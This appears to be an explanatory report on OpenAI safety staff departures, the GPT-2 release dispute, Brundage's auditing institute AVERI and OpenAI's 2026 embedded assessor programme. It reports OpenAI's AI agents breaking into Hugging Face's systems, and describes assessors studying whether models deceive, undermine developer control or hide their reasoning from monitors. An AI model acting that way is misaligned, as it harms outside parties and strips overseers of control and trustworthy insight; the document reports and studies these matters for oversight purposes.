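Achiam's new job had more in common with AGI Readiness. OpenAI wanted its chief futurist to study how AI would reshape society and produce analysis to help institutions prepare, according to a Chinese technology report, *OpenAI再失一名元老！敢跟马斯克拍桌子，Anthropic创始人给他送奖杯* (智东西, 2026). Brundage would have called that working on the world's readiness. But Achiam held the post for less than six months. On 8 July 2026 he announced that he would leave on the 24th, after about nine years at the company. He said that there was no particular reason, that he had been considering it for a long time, and that people could also work for the mission outside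 a frontier lab (秦, *任期不足半年，OpenAI首席未来学家宣布将离职*, 2026).

Other safety staff left around the same time. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) listed Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems; Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics, who had stayed less than a year; and Sandhini Agarwal, who had led AI safety teams and co-written the 2024 paper on external red teaming.

OpenAI did set up another policy team, called Strategic Futures. Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser, joined on 6 July to lead it, and described its job as helping the company's leadership shape frontier AI policy (Ball, 2026). AGI Readiness had advised the leadership on policy too, but it had also told them where the company fell short.

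### The argument over GPT-2

Brundage's most public quarrel with OpenAI after he left was about the release of GPT-2, which he had worked on there. The company announced GPT-2 in February 2019 as a language model that could write a few coherent paragraphs before drifting into nonsense. OpenAI feared misuse, so it withheld the full model and its source code and let a few news outlets try a demonstration version. It later released a partial version, and the full model some months after that. Many academic researchers thought the danger was exaggerated, and some suspected a publicity stunt.

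In March 2025 OpenAI published a document called "How we think about safety and alignment", which attributed this caution to mistaken beliefs about AGI. According to Nolan, the company now expected AGI to arrive gradually. OpenAI reasoned that if AGI were instead going to arrive in a sudden leap, the way to learn about safety would be to handle existing systems far more carefully than their abilities seemed to require. It wrote that it had taken this approach with GPT-2. It now favoured "iterative deployment", which means releasing a system, watching how people use it, and improving the safeguards in response.

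Brundage praised most of the document but rejected this account of GPT-2. He had been closely involved in the decision and said none of it had depended on expecting a sudden leap. OpenAI had released the model in steps and shared what it learned at each one, an approach he called "100% consistent" with iterative deployment. He also said many security experts had thanked the company for its caution.

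Brundage has the stronger historical argument. OpenAI said it had held the model back over "malicious applications", and someone can worry that people will use a text generator for fraud or propaganda without having any theory of how AGI will arrive. Some of his colleagues may still have believed in a sudden leap, and he can't speak for all of them. He also had a personal reason to defend a decision he had helped to make.

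He was more worried about how the new account would affect later decisions. He thought OpenAI was setting up a burden of proof under which people who raised concerns were alarmists unless they had overwhelming evidence of imminent danger, and otherwise the company would "just keep shipping". He called this a very dangerous mentality for advanced AI. GPT-2 turned out to be fairly harmless, but that does not refute him, because a precaution can be reasonable even if the feared harm never comes. But a company that never revises its view of past precautions will keep taking unnecessary ones, and OpenAI was entitled to ask whether its caution over GPT-2 had been needed.

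Robert Trager, co-director of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, told Nolan that iterative deployment works best when a company releases models often and changes little between them, because lessons from one model then apply to the next. He doubted that OpenAI's future systems would be so similar. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI's risks to humanity, said that a gradual rollout can still expose the public to harmful behaviour before anyone has fixed it.

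### An institute for auditing

Brundage co-founded his non-profit, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), in 2025 and launched it publicly in January 2026. It promotes third-party auditing, in which an independent body checks an AI developer's safety and security. Brundage's launch post defined this as requiring auditors to verify the developer's claims and evaluate its systems and practices against relevant standards, using "deep, secure access to non-public information." Someone who tests a finished model from outside can learn how it behaves, but not how the company trained it or how its staff use it internally.

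A paper that Brundage published with more than 30 co-authors at the launch proposes four AI Assurance Levels. Kahn describes Level 1 as some third-party testing with limited access, much like the outside evaluations that the labs already pay for, and Level 4 as "treaty grade", good enough for countries to rely on in an international agreement. Level 4 is a very high bar, since a government that signs such an agreement has to consider that the other side may be cheating. But it addresses a problem Brundage raised when he left OpenAI, that competitors cut corners partly because they can't prove to one another that they are being careful.

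Brundage told Kahn that AVERI was a think tank and did not want to conduct audits itself. He expected accounting and testing firms or new start-ups to do that. In his own post, however, he mentioned plans for a few pilot audits. His colleague Sean McGregor had built BenchRisk, a way of rating the quality of tests for AI models. An auditor could apply it to a company's secret internal tests and vouch for them without revealing their contents.

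Few people have both the technical and governance knowledge that auditing requires, and AI companies make lucrative offers to those who do. Brundage suggested mixed teams drawn from audit firms, cybersecurity companies, safety non-profits and universities. He also worried that auditors would produce poor audits to meet unrealistic deadlines and make money. His model for preventing this was the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the United States created after the Enron scandal to oversee the auditors of public companies.

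The United States had no federal law requiring AI audits, so Brundage looked to people who could demand them for their own reasons. Insurers might refuse to cover an unaudited developer, large customers might refuse to buy from one, and investors might want to know what risks they were taking on. He hoped this would happen before a disaster forced it. He had asked several AI systems to score how much outside scrutiny different technologies receive. The results suggested that scrutiny usually jumps after an accident kills a lot of people, or rises slowly over decades. He told readers not to take the details too seriously, and his argument that companies should not check their own work does not depend on them.

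By its launch, AVERI had raised $7.5 million of the $13 million it wanted, enough to pay for 14 staff over two years. Its funders included Halcyon Futures, Coefficient Giving and Geoff Ralston, a former president of the start-up investor Y Combinator. No single donor provided most of the money. None of the funders was an AI developer, but Brundage did not announce a rule against taking developers' money. AVERI accepted donations from current and former employees of frontier AI companies, but not from executives.

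This is much more independent than an institute funded by OpenAI would have been, which was one of Brundage's options in 2024. Some conflicts of interest remain. Employees who donate may own shares in the companies AVERI wants audited, although Brundage told Kahn that they "would love to see more accountability". Another donor, the AI Underwriting Company, writes standards for insuring AI and would benefit if more companies had to prove they met them. AVERI also needs developers' cooperation for its pilot audits, and Ball, who now works for OpenAI, was one of its advisers at the launch.

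What Brundage has done since leaving fits the reasons he gave for going, some better than others. He had wanted to publish more freely, and within five months he was criticizing OpenAI by name. He had expected to narrow his interests and to combine research with advocacy, and his work at AVERI does both. He told Kahn that he had learned at OpenAI how companies "kind of write their own rules" on outside testing, so the institute grew partly out of what he saw there. This doesn't prove that OpenAI would have stopped him from writing the same paper as an employee.

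His belief that he could achieve more from outside OpenAI is harder to check. OpenAI let outside assessors in ten months after AVERI's launch, but reports on that decision point to a security incident and pressure from a rival, not to Brundage.

### Robinson's resignation and the outside assessors

In early October 2026, David Robinson resigned from OpenAI and explained why in an essay for *The Atlantic*. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026) described him as having led transparency work on the company's safety team. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026), he had been there for three and a half years and said he had led the writing of the safety reports for its major launches. Brundage's teams had worked on OpenAI's first few system cards, but according to these accounts, Robinson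 was on the safety team, not in AGI Readiness.

Robinson wrote that OpenAI's culture was broken. He described iterative deployment as trial and error, which "by its very nature, guarantees periodic failures", and said the failures were growing as the systems became more capable. He cited as an example OpenAI's AI agents breaking into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. He went further than Brundage, who had defended iterative deployment in 2025 and objected only to using it as an excuse for less caution.

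Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* that Robinson wanted AI companies to learn from nuclear power plants, which use slow planning and layers of backup so that one person's mistake can't cause a disaster. Engineers understand how a reactor fails much better than anyone understands how an AI agent might, which limits the comparison but is hardly a reason to move faster.

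Robinson's criticism deserves weight because someone who writes safety reports sees what a company knows before each launch. He also said he was leaving over safety, which Brundage had not. OpenAI replied that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving its live monitoring of models. Stronger evidence in its favor is that it shelved the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra that same week because the model had failed the company's safety tests. A company that put every launch ahead of safety probably would not have done this, but one shelved launch is little evidence about the others.

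On 16 November OpenAI announced that it would let four outside organisations work inside the company as "embedded assessors". According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Altman had promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" in September, after details of the Hugging Face attack came out and Anthropic said it would set up such a programme. OpenAI presented the assessments as a complement to its safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that an activity such as training a new model is acceptably safe. When a company writes its own safety case, it matters who else can examine the evidence.

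The four assessors have different jobs. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of whether OpenAI's internal tests catch behaviour such as deception and manipulation. METR will look for misbehaviour that OpenAI's tests and monitors may have missed during the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thought this looked a lot like contract work.

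Apollo Research has the broadest task. Six of its staff will spend four months investigating whether models try to undermine their developers' control, according to Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They will examine whether training rewards such behaviour, whether hard tests provoke it, whether it has happened when OpenAI's staff used the models, and whether anyone would notice the reasoning behind it. If a model could hide its reasoning, it would be much less reassuring that nobody had caught it misbehaving.

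Apollo's publication terms, which Mowshowitz quotes, are fairly good. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but it can't ask for a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can tell readers how the removals affect what they can conclude. But it can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

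The assessors will see unreleased models, training data and monitoring records, which goes well beyond the limited testing at the lowest level of AVERI's scale. They are working largely under OpenAI's rules. In September the company had published the areas and principles it wanted assessors to follow, including time to fix problems before publication (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). OpenAI told NPR that no standards for embedded evaluations existed yet and that it hoped to help establish them. Brundage had complained in January about companies setting the rules for their own assessments, but someone has to write the first rules, and no law required OpenAI to let assessors in.

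Mowshowitz welcomed the programme and found the assessors credible, but he concluded that it did not fulfil Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. She thought interviews were important because employees can tell assessors what they are missing.

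Brundage had told his colleagues in 2024 that they had an obligation to speak up. Under Apollo's terms, if an employee approaches the assessors without OpenAI's advance approval, the assessors must involve the company before any substantive conversation. OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the approved list. That helps an assessor who already knows whom to ask for, but not an employee who wants to raise a concern without the company finding out.
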